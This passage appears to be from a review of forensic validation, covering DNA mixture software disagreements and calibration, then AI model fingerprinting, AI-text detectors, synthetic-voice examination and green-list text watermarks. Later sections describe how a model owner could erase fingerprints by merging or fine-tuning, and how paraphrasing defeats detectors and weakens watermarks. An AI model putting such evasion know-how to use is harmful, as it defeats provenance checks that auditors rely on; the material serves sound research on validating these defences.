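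Quantitative programs also estimate how much DNA each person contributed and how quickly peaks shrink as fragments get longer. They use these estimates to predict the height of each peak, and from that the probability of drop-out. An allele expected to reach 30 RFU will often fall below a threshold of 40, while one expected to reach 400 almost never will. If the sample has degraded, a missing long fragment is less surprising than a missing short one. The extra information helps. In a comparison in Gill and colleagues' 2021 review, EuroForMix supported true contributors more often than LRmix did, at similar rates of false support.

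The three quantitative programs handle unknown quantities differently. EuroForMix is usually run with maximum likelihood, which finds the single best-fitting set of values for unknowns such as the amounts of DNA and the degradation. STRmix averages over many plausible values and uses the laboratory's past data to determine how much peaks normally vary. TrueAllele also averages, and its developers say it needs no threshold for peak height because it models background noise explicitly.

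These differences often have little effect. Cheng and colleagues (2021) ran EuroForMix and STRmix on 129 mixtures from a public dataset. For known contributors without rare alleles, 84% of the LRs were within a factor of 100 of each other. A hundredfold gap is small if both LRs are in the billions, but it could decide a case if one is 5 and the other is 500.

Differences between users can change a result more than differences between programs. The 2021 review describes an exercise in which LRmix results for one mixture ranged from 2,600 to 320 trillion, mainly because users chose different values for drop-out, drop-in and population structure. In another exercise, STRmix users submitted 173 responses for a single sample. Nine wrongly excluded a true contributor because the analyst had assumed one person too few. The rest ranged from about 20,000 to 4 million.

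### The plastic bag

The best-documented disagreement comes from a federal drug case in California. It concerns a faint DNA mixture on the outside of a plastic bag, one of two drug packages tested at the defendant's request. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) reports that results from both STRmix and TrueAllele supported the defendant not being a contributor. STRmix gave an LR of 24, which is modest evidence, while TrueAllele gave very strong evidence, with an LR of 1.2 million to 16.7 million depending on the reference population.

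The prosecution, which Thompson advised, asked the court for a hearing to exclude the DNA evidence, but the court never ruled on the request. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) write in their commentary on Thompson's article that the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence, and that the court accepted a plea in March 2023. Perlin works for Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele.

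Thompson examined the profile locus by locus and attributed the gap to differences in peak thresholds, estimates of how much DNA each person contributed, and modelling methods, and to what he calls an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used to assign LRs at some loci. He concluded that such results depend on contestable assumptions and that developers should validate the programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

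Two replies argue that the programs disagreed mainly because they had received different data. The laboratory gave STRmix only the peaks above 40 RFU. By Perlin and colleagues' count, that was 24 peaks at 14 loci, while TrueAllele used 210 peaks across all 21 loci. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), who include John Buckleton, a developer of the rival program STRmix, make the same point in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*.

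Above 40 RFU, nothing visible in the profile contradicted the defendant's presence, but five loci lacked alleles he should have contributed. These loci had the shortest fragments in each dye colour, so degradation was a poor explanation for the missing alleles. There were 11 more peaks between 25 and 40 RFU, of which four fitted the defendant and seven did not.

Kalafut and colleagues then reran STRmix with a threshold of 25 RFU, and the LR in favour of non-contribution rose to about 125,000. Two loci, D2S441 and D22S1045, together accounted for a factor of roughly 1,500, because both had newly included peaks from a second person that did not match the defendant. The remaining factor of about 85 came from smaller contributions, none stronger than about 3 to 1 against him.

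Perlin and colleagues tried ten thresholds from 0 to 90 RFU. Together with the runs by Kalafut and colleagues, they give a picture of how much the settings mattered:

| Run | Threshold (RFU) | Assumed contributors | LR for non-contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix, Perlin and colleagues | 90 | 2 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, as reported in the case | 40 | 2 | 24 |
| STRmix, Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | 2 | about 125,000 |
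| STRmix, Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | 3 | about 20 |
| STRmix, Perlin and colleagues | 20 | 2 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, Perlin and colleagues | 10 | 2 | 4.8 million |
| STRmix, Kalafut and colleagues | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| TrueAllele, as reported | none | 2 | 1.2 to 16.7 million |

The two-person runs at low thresholds bring STRmix close to TrueAllele, so the input data probably explain most of the gap.

 

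Perlin and colleagues conclude that more data gave more information. This held as the peak threshold was lowered to 20 RFU, but lowering it from 20 to 10 RFU added 16 peaks and made the result about six times weaker.

The assumed number of contributors mattered at least as much as the threshold. At 10 RFU, STRmix gave an LR of 4.8 million assuming two people and 4 assuming three, although different teams did these runs and may have used different settings. Kalafut and colleagues found no sign of a third person at any threshold and assumed three only to show the effect. An extra unknown person can account for peaks and gaps that would otherwise be hard to explain, which pulls the LR towards 1.

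Both replies also dispute parts of the locus-by-locus comparison. STRmix's genotype weights are probabilities of the data given a genotype, and TrueAllele's are probabilities of a genotype given the data, so the two can't be compared directly. Perlin and colleagues say TrueAllele gave two genotypes, at loci D1 and D22, probabilities of about 0.0002, whereas Thompson thought it had ruled them out. They defend the supposedly ad hoc procedure as a minimum LR based on a validation study of drop-out. These points don't affect the STRmix reruns, which are stronger evidence that the inputs mattered.

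However, the reruns also support Thompson's broader concern. A laboratory chose 40 RFU when it validated its instrument, but 25 would have made the same evidence about 5,000 times stronger. A court given only the number 24 would not have known how much it depended on that choice.

Thompson recommends repeating the analysis at different thresholds and reporting any large difference. Kalafut and colleagues object that this leaves the analyst with several LRs and no way to tell which is best, because lower thresholds let in both real and false peaks. They also worry that analysts will choose whichever threshold gives the LR they want. These are convincing reasons not to choose a threshold after seeing the results, but less convincing reasons not to disclose the sensitivity, since a laboratory could fix one threshold in advance for its main result and still report how much other thresholds would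 change it.

The agreement between the programs at low thresholds does not show that either is right, because nobody knows who touched the bag. TrueAllele's reported false-negative rate of 1 in 222 million does not show that it is right either, because the program calculates that rate from its own model. No laboratory could check the rate by testing 222 million known samples.

The number 24 is also ambiguous. It corresponds to an LR of 0.042 for the defendant as a contributor, but Kalafut and colleagues give the reported LR as 0.11. The difference may arise because the analyst reported a lower bound. Thompson points out that a lower bound makes the exclusion look stronger when the LR is below 1. *Assessing Uncertainty in LR Assignments from DNA Evidence* (2023) acknowledges that STRmix's lower bound is often but not always conservative.

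Programs can also disagree about which side the evidence favours. In New York v. Hillary, STRmix gave an LR of about 300,000 for the suspect's DNA being in scrapings from a victim's fingernails. In an email quoted by Kalafut and colleagues, TrueAllele's developer wrote that his program found no statistical support for a match. One proposal in the 2021 review is to report such a case as inconclusive, and to report the most cautious LR when all the programs fall on the same side of 1. For the plastic bag, that would mean reporting 24. The rule is simple, but it would let the least informative input override the rest.

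### Fitting the unknowns or averaging over them

Programs can disagree even when they are given the same inputs. Buckleton, Susik and colleagues (2023), in *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix™*, trace one persistent difference to the programs' mathematics. For people who did not contribute to the sample, EuroForMix often gives LRs close to 1 where STRmix gives much lower ones. Three of the paper's authors develop STRmix, though they state that they have no financial interest in it.

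EuroForMix fits values such as the mixture proportions and peak variability twice, once assuming the suspect contributed and once assuming he did not. If an innocent suspect fits the profile badly, the program can partly compensate by changing the mixture proportions or allowing peaks to vary more. In some comparisons with non-contributors, the fitted variability was up to 3.34 times larger when the suspect was included. The resulting ratio compares the best explanation under each assumption, which differs from comparing how probable the evidence is under each.

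Suppose a locus has two peaks, 1,000 RFU at allele A and 1,100 at allele B, and the suspect has two copies of B. One person with A and B would explain the peaks well, and so would that person plus a trace of the suspect's DNA, which would account for the slightly taller B peak. Maximum likelihood uses the amount of suspect DNA that best fits the peaks and gives an LR of 1.04. Averaging over every amount from 0 to 30,000 RFU gives an LR of 0.0088, because nearly all those amounts would make the B peak far too tall.

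But the averaged answer depends on the range of values used. With an upper limit of 3,000 RFU instead of 30,000, the LR would be about ten times larger, so it would still favour the defence, but much less strongly. Averaging avoids the overly generous fit but requires deciding beforehand which values are plausible. STRmix has data from past samples to help with that decision.

A much harder test used a mixture that NIST built from four people's DNA in equal amounts, with no more than four different alleles at any locus. It looks like a mixture of three people. The testers then invented a non-contributor by combining alleles from the real contributors. EuroForMix gave an LR of about 1.5 million in favour of this person having contributed, while STRmix gave an LR of about 1 in 1.7 billion. When EuroForMix assumed he had contributed, it estimated roughly equal shares for the three contributors,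 and when it assumed he had not, it estimated two people in a ratio of about two to one.

EuroForMix gave an LR above 1 for 99.98% of 10,000 invented people of this kind. STRmix did so for 41%, which is better but still high. Such people would be rare in real casework, since all their alleles came from the mixture.

An AI auditor who models an unknown fine-tuning run faces a similar choice. If the auditor uses whatever amount of retraining best explains the differences between a suspect model and its supposed parent, many unrelated models may also fit tolerably well. Averaging over possible amounts of retraining would avoid this, but the auditor has no equivalent of a laboratory's past samples for estimating how likely each amount is.

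### Do low likelihood ratios mean what they should?

Finding out which of two programs is right requires a calibration test on cases with known answers. Buckleton and colleagues stress that comparing the programs with each other cannot show this.

Buckleton and colleagues used results from Cheng and colleagues' mixtures, with 338 comparisons to true contributors and 31,912 to non-contributors. The table gives their counts and the LR those counts imply, which is the ratio of true contributors to non-contributors multiplied by 31,912/338 to adjust for the unequal numbers of comparisons. For a calibrated program, the implied LR should fall within the range in the first column.

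| LR the program gave | STRmix: true / false | Implied LR | EuroForMix: true / false | Implied LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 2 / 324 | 0.58 | 1 / 5,714 | 0.017 |
| 1 to 10 | 4 / 82 | 4.6 | 3 / 2,073 | 0.14 |
| 10 to 100 | 2 / 18 | 10 | 3 / 151 | 1.9 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4 / 2 | 190 | 5 / 27 | 17 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 12 / 3 | 380 | 3 / 3 | 94 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 11 / 2 | 520 | 16 / 9 | 170 |
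| 100,000 to 1 million | 9 / 4 | 210 | 12 / 3 | 380 |

In this dataset, an EuroForMix LR between 1 and 10 was evidence of about 7 to 1 that the person had not contributed, although an LR in that range is supposed to be weak evidence that they had. STRmix did well up to about 1,000. These rows contain very few true contributors, so the implied LRs are rough, but EuroForMix gave 2,073 non-contributors an LR between 1 and 10, which is too many to explain by chance.

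STRmix also fell short for LRs above 1,000, though Buckleton and colleagues say that the counts in that range are too small to judge accuracy. Still, if LRs are calibrated, at most one non-contributor in 100,000 should get an LR above 100,000, or about 0.3 of the 31,912 tested. STRmix gave four non-contributors LRs that high, and EuroForMix gave three. Many comparisons used the same mixtures, so one or two difficult profiles might be responsible.

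Buckleton and colleagues acknowledge that EuroForMix's leniency protects against wrongly excluding a true contributor when the input contains an error or the copying process has gone badly wrong.

Some laboratories avoid the problem by not reporting low LRs. The Netherlands Forensic Institute, which uses EuroForMix, does not report any below 10,000. German advisory groups recommend calling any LR below a million inconclusive, partly because four programs had differed by a factor of 10,000 on the same samples. Buckleton and colleagues object that this can hurt people who were not there, because an LR well below 1 is evidence in their favour and a court should hear it.

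*Using the Nondonor Distribution to Improve Communication and Inform Decision Making* proposes keeping low LRs and explaining them by showing which values non-contributors tend to get. In the dataset above, about 0.6% of non-contributors had a EuroForMix LR over 10, compared with 0.09% for STRmix. A jury told that the LR is 20 could also learn how often that program gives a non-contributor an LR above 10.

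## When do tests on known samples tell us about an unknown case?

Nobody can check a crime-scene result against the truth, because nobody knows for certain who left the DNA. Laboratories instead validate their methods by running them on samples from known donors and counting the errors. Those counts are informative about a case only if the test samples resemble the evidence. The conditions a study covers are called its validation range. *Summarized Information from Publicly Accessible Validation Studies* (Butler, 2024) quotes the FBI's rule that laboratories must test mixtures with the numbers of contributors, amounts of DNA and mixture ratios that they expect to interpret in casework.

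Butler also summarises the tests behind GlobalFiler, a commercial kit for copying DNA. The testers made one-nanogram mixtures of DNA from a single pair of people. At a ratio of five to one, all of the minor contributor's distinctive alleles appeared in every one of six runs, but at eight to one, they all appeared in only three of six.

A twenty-to-one mixture would be outside that range. The minor contributor's share of a nanogram would be about 48 picograms, and drop-out was frequent at 30 to 50 picograms in the NIST dilution experiments described earlier. An analyst can therefore predict missing alleles at twenty to one, but only by relying on those experiments and on the physics of sampling a few molecules. Extrapolating beyond a validation range always needs a separate argument of this kind, because good results at eight to one do not by themselves show what will happen at twenty to one.

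### A valid method can still mislead

In 2016 PCAST, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, reviewed several forensic methods. It distinguished foundational validity, meaning that studies have shown a method can work, from validity as applied, meaning that people use it reliably in practice. In one of its examples, laboratories found the same woman's DNA on swabs from the scenes of more than 40 crimes in three countries because she worked in the factory that made the swabs. Investigators tested more than 3,000 women before discovering this. The laboratories had correctly detected her DNA each time, but she had nothing to do with the crimes.

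PCAST accepted DNA analysis as foundationally valid for samples from one person and for simple mixtures of two. For complex mixtures, those with three or more people, it accepted some programs, but only for three-person mixtures in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA, according to the passage quoted by the DC Department of Forensic Sciences. A later addendum, as quoted in *Internal validation of STRmix™* (Bright, Richards and colleagues, 2018), applies the 20% minimum to the person of interest instead. A mixture in proportions of 60, 30 and 10 therefore falls outside the original limit but within the later one if the suspect matches the 60% share.

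PCAST also objected that the few studies of DNA mixtures from four or five people often used only a few sets of donors, and sometimes just one. Critics thought PCAST had overlooked evidence. Its addendum quotes a Justice Department statement, issued the day the report came out, that the report omitted numerous published studies.

### The reply from STRmix's developers and users

Bright and colleagues, who include STRmix's developers, collected 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories. The laboratories had made the mixtures for their own validation studies, and the developers did not choose which to include.

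| Apparent contributors | Mixtures | Different groups of donors | Mixtures with a contributor below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,591 | 205 | 69.5% |
| 4 | 1,136 | 132 | 96.5% |
| 5 | 98 | 14 | 100% |

The study therefore went well beyond PCAST's limit. The evidence is weakest for mixtures of five people, because the 98 mixtures came from only 14 groups of donors. Remixing the same people's DNA in new proportions tests the effect of the proportions but gives little information about how results vary between groups of people.

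For each mixture, the team compared the profile with its true donors and with 10,000 simulated strangers. In about 20 million comparisons with strangers, a calibrated program should give at most about 2,000 LRs of 10,000 or higher. The team found 20, the highest of which was about 506,000.

Four of the 20 million strangers had LRs above 100,000, which is about 1/600 of STRmix's rate in the smaller dataset from the previous section. The two studies used different mixtures and different non-contributors, so neither rate is a fixed property of the program.

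Validation can also remove errors that would remain in casework. When STRmix wrongly excluded a true donor, Bright and colleagues looked for the cause. They corrected human errors, such as a wrong reference profile, and recalculated the result. If the instrument had failed to separate two neighbouring alleles, they left out that locus. This is a sensible way to test software, but it depends on knowing which exclusions are wrong, and an analyst working on a real case would not know that.

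They also postponed PCAST's question about when and why different programs give substantially different answers, as two did for the plastic bag.

### What NIST found and what it changed

NIST published *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review by Butler, Iyer and colleagues, as a draft in June 2021 and in final form in December 2024. For both versions, the reviewers looked for evidence that an outsider could check. The final version concludes that public validation data lack the details, such as protocols and test conditions, needed to assess reliability independently.

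Laboratories have much of the data in their files, but accreditation rules have not required them to publish it, and journal editors often consider such studies too routine. Several laboratories invited the NIST team to inspect their files privately and pointed out that accreditation assessors had already done so. The team declined because outsiders would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory. The Austin case supports that decision, since auditors had approved that laboratory too.

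The review originally aimed to assess reliability from public data. In the biggest change between the versions, Butler and colleagues decided after reading the comments that they could not assess the programs' LRs overall even with more data, because no LR has a true value to compare it with. They also warn against applying any general statement about reliability to a particular case. To judge reliability in a particular case, they say, the assessor needs validation data from known samples of similar complexity.

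The list of key takeaways also no longer includes the draft's statement that nobody had set criteria for an acceptable level of reliability. One new takeaway is that probabilistic genotyping is the best available tool for mixtures, provided that validation on similar samples supports its use. Another is a request that two standards bodies set common formats for validation data and recommend publishing it.

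Peter Gill's comments, published by NIST (2021), probably best show why the aim changed. He agreed that the lack of published data was a shortcoming, but he saw a paradox in defining reliability as consistent accuracy while accepting that there is no true likelihood ratio. He added that tests on known samples describe a system in general, whereas in casework the truth is unknown.

Gill's argument rules out calling a single likelihood ratio (LR) accurate. A laboratory can still test calibration on mixtures similar to the one in the case, because this requires only knowing who contributed to each test sample.

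Other researchers tried to show that results carry over between laboratories. Kalafut (2022) presented a study with 115 mixtures from eight laboratories and more than 61 million LRs, and called it a direct response to the NIST review. According to ISHI News' *Evaluation of Inter-laboratory Probabilistic Genotyping Parameters*, the study examined whether STRmix settings tuned in one laboratory work on mixtures from another. *A sensitivity analysis to determine the robustness of STRmix™* reports negligible differences in LRs when a laboratory borrowed settings from others with similar technology and protocols. This is good evidence that a laboratory need not repeat every experiment, but it does not show how well the method works on mixtures harder than any the laboratories tested.

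### Averages over easy and hard samples

A study's overall error rate is a weighted average of its error rates under different conditions:

average error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

Here e is the error rate under one condition and w is the share of test samples from that condition. The test's designers choose w. Suppose 900 easy samples have an error rate of 1% and 100 hard ones have an error rate of 30%. The average error rate is 3.9%. Adding another 9,000 easy samples lowers it to about 1.3%, but the risk in a hard case is still 30%.

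Companies that sell proficiency tests can face commercial pressure to keep the share of easy samples high. PCAST reports that the president of Collaborative Testing Services, the main seller of forensic proficiency tests, said the community prefers easy tests and that a company might lose business by offering harder ones. Butler and colleagues found that current DNA proficiency tests mostly use samples from one person or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA.

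An AI-text detector's false-positive rate can vary widely between groups of documents, even at a fixed threshold. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) used 1,079 machine-written and 803 human-written Russian documents to test a classifier trained on 22 features of style. Each test held out one group of documents from training, such as a genre or a source, and used a threshold of 0.5. Across 18 such tests, the median false-positive rate was 3.8%, but individual rates ranged from 2.6% to 31%.

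The 31% is an average from the test that left search-optimised web articles out of training. In that test, the classifier flagged 52% of the human-written scientific texts. The 3.8% is therefore little help in judging whether this detector has wrongly accused a scientist.

The median may also be a poor guide to texts from elsewhere, because every source in the collection supplied only human or only machine writing. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise the source. Kirichenko trained one only on the source's identity, and it typically ranked the two classes perfectly. But at the 0.5 threshold, it typically flagged every human document from a source that was not in its training data.

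Small changes in how the text was prepared also mattered. In one machine-written document, removing the bold markers made the software treat some headings as ordinary prose, although all 14,485 characters of the extracted text stayed the same. The classifier's probability of machine authorship fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23. Validation therefore covers the whole procedure, including how the software cleans a text, and an examiner who changes the cleaning step needs to repeat the validation.

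Averages across examiners can be just as misleading. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested two of the three people who routinely compare voices for criminal cases in the Czech Republic. Together they detected 84% of Czech sentences from fully fake recordings made with YourTTS, a 2022 system, but 63% of those made in 2024 with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. In English, they detected 94% and 65%.

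Neither examiner scored close to 63% on either the genuine or the fake sentences. Examiner A accepted all 16 genuine Czech sentences but detected only 4 of the 16 fully fake ElevenLabs sentences. Examiner B detected all 16 fakes but accepted only 5 of the 16 genuine sentences. Anyone relying on one examiner would need that examiner's own results.

The experiment also shows that a method can address a different question from the one in the case. Examiner A then analysed the Czech recordings with the usual forensic tools, which produce an LR for whether two recordings have the same speaker. Four genuine recordings had LRs from 3.1 to 388. Two of four fully fake ElevenLabs recordings had LRs of 14.9 and 32.7, and the examiner did not flag either as synthetic, despite being told to consider that possibility. A good clone should sound like the speaker, so a high LR is not necessarily a mistake.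 But a laboratory could validate speaker comparison thoroughly and still have no evidence about whether a human spoke.

The study included only two examiners and four Czech speakers, so it cannot show how common such failures are. Malinka and colleagues recommend checking whether a recording falls within the conditions for which a synthetic-speech detector was validated. If it does not, the laboratory should test the detector on recordings of known origin made under similar conditions. If the laboratory cannot obtain any, it should report the origin as inconclusive.

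### One fingerprint with two opposite results

Two papers from January 2026 show how much test conditions can affect results for AI models. Both tested Instructional Fingerprinting, in which a developer trains a model to give a fixed reply to unusual prompts. If a suspect model gives the same reply, it probably came from the fingerprinted one. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the fingerprint's performance after fine-tuning unreliable, while *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it survived completely. The two papers have the same first author, and each uses this fingerprint as a baseline for its own new method.

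The fingerprint worked on 100% of prompts in every model before further training. Both teams then used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

| Paper | Model | Further training | Prompts that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KinGuard* | LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B | Two passes over Alpaca (52,000 examples), Dolly (15,000) or ShareGPT (6,000) | 0% in all six tests |
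| *KinGuard* | Qwen2.5-7B | The same | Alpaca 12.5%, Dolly 37.5%, ShareGPT 87.5% |
| *DNF* | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Two rounds using the first 5,000 examples, shortened, from Dolly or UltraChat | 100% in both tests |

The amount of training is one possible explanation. *DNF* used a third as many Dolly examples as *KinGuard* and shortened them. In Qwen, the fingerprint also survived better with smaller datasets. But the model also matters, because 6,000 ShareGPT examples erased the fingerprint from both LLaMA models and left most of it in Qwen. The datasets differ in content as well as size.

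No model appears in both sets of tests, so we can't separate these causes using the papers' results. A small experiment could start to separate them by running both Dolly recipes on both Mistral and LLaMA2. Until somebody does that, "robust to fine-tuning" and "unreliable after fine-tuning" are both too broad, because each result applies to particular models after particular training.

This difference affects what an auditor can conclude from a failed test. Suppose a suspect model gives the expected response to none of the fingerprint prompts. If its owner had used the *DNF* recipe on Mistral, this would be strong evidence that the model did not come from the fingerprinted one, since true descendants kept the fingerprint. If its owner had used the *KinGuard* recipe on LLaMA2, the same result would be almost useless, since a true descendant would fail too.

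Some results hold up across recipes. Both papers also tested what appears to be the same fingerprint, called Chain&Hash in one and HashChain in the other. Further training reduced it to 0% in ten of eleven tests and to 10% in the other. An auditor therefore has better grounds for expecting this fingerprint to disappear after an unfamiliar fine-tune than for predicting what happens to Instructional Fingerprinting.

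### Building a grid of transformations

If an auditor does not know what happened to a model, the validation study has to cover many possibilities. It can use a grid, with types of transformation along one side and strengths along the other. Strength could be the number of training examples for fine-tuning, the other model's share for merging, the number of bits for quantisation, and the fraction of words replaced or removed for text. The testers put both true descendants and unrelated models through each combination, or cell.

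*DNF* contains part of such a grid, for one of the paper's own fingerprints. The team merged three fingerprinted models with other models in nine proportions and by two methods. Task Arithmetic adds together the weight changes from both models, while TIES-Merging first removes small or conflicting changes. A selection of the results shows the percentage of fingerprint prompts that still worked:

| Fingerprinted model's share | Mistral, Task | Mistral, TIES | LLaMA3, Task | LLaMA3, TIES | Falcon3, Task | Falcon3, TIES |
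|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 97 | 99 | 87 | 97 | 95 | 100 |
| 40% | 66 | 94 | 1 | 90 | 77 | 100 |
| 30% | 0 | 59 | 0 | 78 | 18 | 100 |
| 10% | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 100 |

The average across all 54 cells is about 73%, but only three cells are within ten percentage points of it. Extrapolating is risky here too. With Task Arithmetic, LLaMA3's fingerprint worked on 87% of prompts at an equal share but only 1% at a 40% share. Someone who tested only equal shares would have had little reason to expect that drop. With TIES-Merging, Falcon3's fingerprint was intact even at a 10% share, where LLaMA3's was nearly gone. There is no equivalent of the sampling physics that lets a DNA analyst predict drop-out in a smaller sample.

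To learn how well a detector handles a new type of change, testers should hold out whole families of transformations. They might set the threshold using fine-tuned and quantised models, then test on merged ones, and repeat the process, holding out each family in turn. Splitting the models at random would put close relatives of the test models into the data used to set the threshold, which would overstate how well the detector handles new types of change. Testers should also hold out whole base models, because LLaMA3 and Falcon3 behaved so differently.

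The results for each cell should include the number of independent cases. If a detector's false-positive rate is 1%, the chance of no false alarms in n independent innocent cases is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 299. If a cell has 20 independent innocent models and no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 14%, so it cannot support a claimed rate of 1%. Twenty fine-tunes of one base model may count as far fewer than 20 independent cases, just as the 98 five-person mixtures came from only 14 groups of people.

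Results should also show which planned tests were not run. Kirichenko planned sixteen changes to texts and carried out ten. The report lists the other six, including paraphrase, translation and machine rewriting, so a reader can see that the study provides no evidence about paraphrased documents.

The auditor then has to test whether the suspect falls inside the grid. Before running the detector, they can compare the suspect with the models in each cell. Useful measurements might include prediction error on ordinary text, the size of the weight changes if the weights are available, and the model's prompt format. A text examiner could compare length, genre and formatting. If the suspect's prediction error is higher than that of any model in the grid, the published error rates do not cover it.

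This check can show that a case is outside the grid, but passing it does not prove that the case is inside. A model trained by an unfamiliar method may have ordinary prediction error and still have lost its fingerprint. Auditors can measure this weakness using the held-out families. If the check usually accepts merged models when the grid contains only fine-tuned ones, it is too lenient to be relied on for other new methods.

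### An owner who is trying to avoid detection

Even a large grid covers only the changes its designers thought of. An owner who wants to hide a model's origin can look for a change outside the grid, or combine several that the designers tested separately. The owner may also find a change that works in the grid itself, such as Task Arithmetic with a 30% share, which erased the fingerprint from Mistral and LLaMA3 in the table above. If the prompts leak, the owner can block them without changing the weights.

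Against such an owner, the relevant figure is the lowest detection rate they can reach with changes they are willing to make, not the average over the grid or the result for a typical cell. The owner usually wants the model to remain useful, which limits how much they will damage it. This limit helps only if removing the signal also damages the model. The merging results give no assurance that it does, because the other model in the merge can itself be capable.

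A grid is still useful in these cases because any cell with a low detection rate shows that evasion is possible, and results for innocent models can provide information about false alarms. To assess the detection rate, developers need a separate test in which a skilled team knows the method and tries to defeat it within a stated budget. If the team fails, that is evidence that attackers with similar skills and resources would also fail, but a more capable attacker might still succeed.

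## How much watermark evidence survives editing and paraphrase?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's provider adds as the model generates text. The provider can calculate how often unmarked text would show the pattern by chance, so it does not need a set of unmarked texts that went through the same changes as the suspect text. But it cannot calculate how much of the pattern remains after someone edits the text.

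### How a green-list watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) introduced the best-known design, the green list. Researchers often call it KGW, after the first three authors.

A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each step. Before the model picks a token, the watermarking software uses the previous token and a secret key to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then picks as usual. If several words would fit, the bonus makes a green one more likely. If only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the model usually picks it even when it is red, so the text still reads normally.

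To test a text, somebody with the key recreates the lists at each position and counts the green tokens. They do not need the model. They then compute a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its chance level:

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, n is the number of tokens scored, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples, a quarter of the vocabulary was green, so a 36-token passage should have had about 9 green tokens by chance. It had 28, which gives a z-score above 7 and a p-value of about 6 in 100 trillion.

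### Why editing does not raise the false-positive rate

Suppose half the vocabulary is green. Somebody who does not know the key chooses words without regard to which are green, so each word has a 50% chance of being green, whatever the word is. The number of green tokens in a text of n tokens therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. He, Shang and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* that this requires only that the words be chosen independently of the key's random numbers.

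Paraphrasing an unmarked text does not change its chance of a false alarm, so the auditor can calculate the p-value without knowing the text's history. Editing a marked text makes the watermark harder to detect, but the auditor still calculates the p-value the same way.

Detectors that look for general signs of machine writing lack this protection. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine of them to flag 1% of human documents and then paraphrased those documents. Three of the detectors then flagged 14% to 20% of them. By contrast, *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for models built from many specialised sub-networks and reports that its detector flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts that had no watermark.

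### When the p-value is wrong

The coin-toss calculation assumes that each token is an independent toss, but repeated phrases violate this assumption. With a given key, "Obama" after "Barack" is always green or always red, so a text that repeats the name ten times provides only one toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once. *ByteMark* (2026) measured the effect of counting every repeat, using a watermark that works on bytes. A cutoff of z > 2 should flag 2.3% of human texts, but it flagged 5.1% of Chinese texts and 4.0% of German ones.

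Removing repeats within a text does not fully solve the problem, because different texts share common phrases. If a provider's key happens to make many of these phrases green, it raises the scores of many unmarked texts at once. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a key that raises the green share of ordinary text from 0.5 to 0.505. This adds 0.01√n to the expected z-score of a text with n tokens. Longer texts usually make a test more reliable, but here they increase the error, from 0.14 at 200 tokens to 3.2 at 100,000.

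Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 keys on 100 unmarked texts and kept the one whose p-values were spread most evenly between 0 and 1. They then checked the false-positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. *TextSeal* (2026) reports a similar check of another watermark on a million Wikipedia passages, with good results.

A false-positive rate measured on Wikipedia text may not hold for other kinds of text. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) tested 1,000 keys at a target false-positive rate of 1%. For KGW, the average rate was close to the target on both web text (1.00%) and computer code (1.13%). But 23.8% of the keys had a rate above 1.5% on code, compared with 0.1% on web text. One of the two SynthID versions tested flagged 34% of unmarked code on average.

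A green list that does not come from a key can be worse. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026), a green list that a model learned from data covered 28% to 31% of human text instead of the expected 25%. That excess would raise the expected z-score of an unmarked text with 200 scored units by about 1 to 2.

### How quickly the signal fades

For a watermark, the retention, ε, is the share of scored tokens that still carry the signal. Suppose marked text is 75% green before editing and that every token whose signal is lost goes back to a 50% chance of being green. The green share after editing is then 0.5 + 0.25ε, so the expected count is 0.25εn above its chance level. One standard deviation of the chance count is 0.5√n. Dividing the first by the second gives

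expected z = 0.5ε√n

| Retention ε | Expected z at 200 tokens | Share of 200-token texts with z above 4 | Tokens needed for an expected z of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | over 99.9% | 64 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 31% | 256 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 3% | 711 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | under 0.1% | 6,400 |

The last column is 64/ε², so halving the retention quadruples the length needed. At the length listed, only about half of marked texts would have a z above 4, because 4 is the average z.

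The cutoff strongly affects the detection rate in the middle of the table. A z-score above 4 occurs by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 unmarked texts. An auditor who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% can lower the cutoff to about 2.3, which raises the detection rate at a retention of 0.5 from 31% to about 89%.

An edited text usually keeps a smaller share of its watermark signal than of its original words. A token keeps its signal only if the preceding tokens that determined its lists are also intact. If an editor replaces one token in five at random, about 64% of positions keep their signal when the lists depend on one previous token (0.8²), and 41% when they depend on three (0.8⁴). An examiner who has only the edited text cannot measure either figure.

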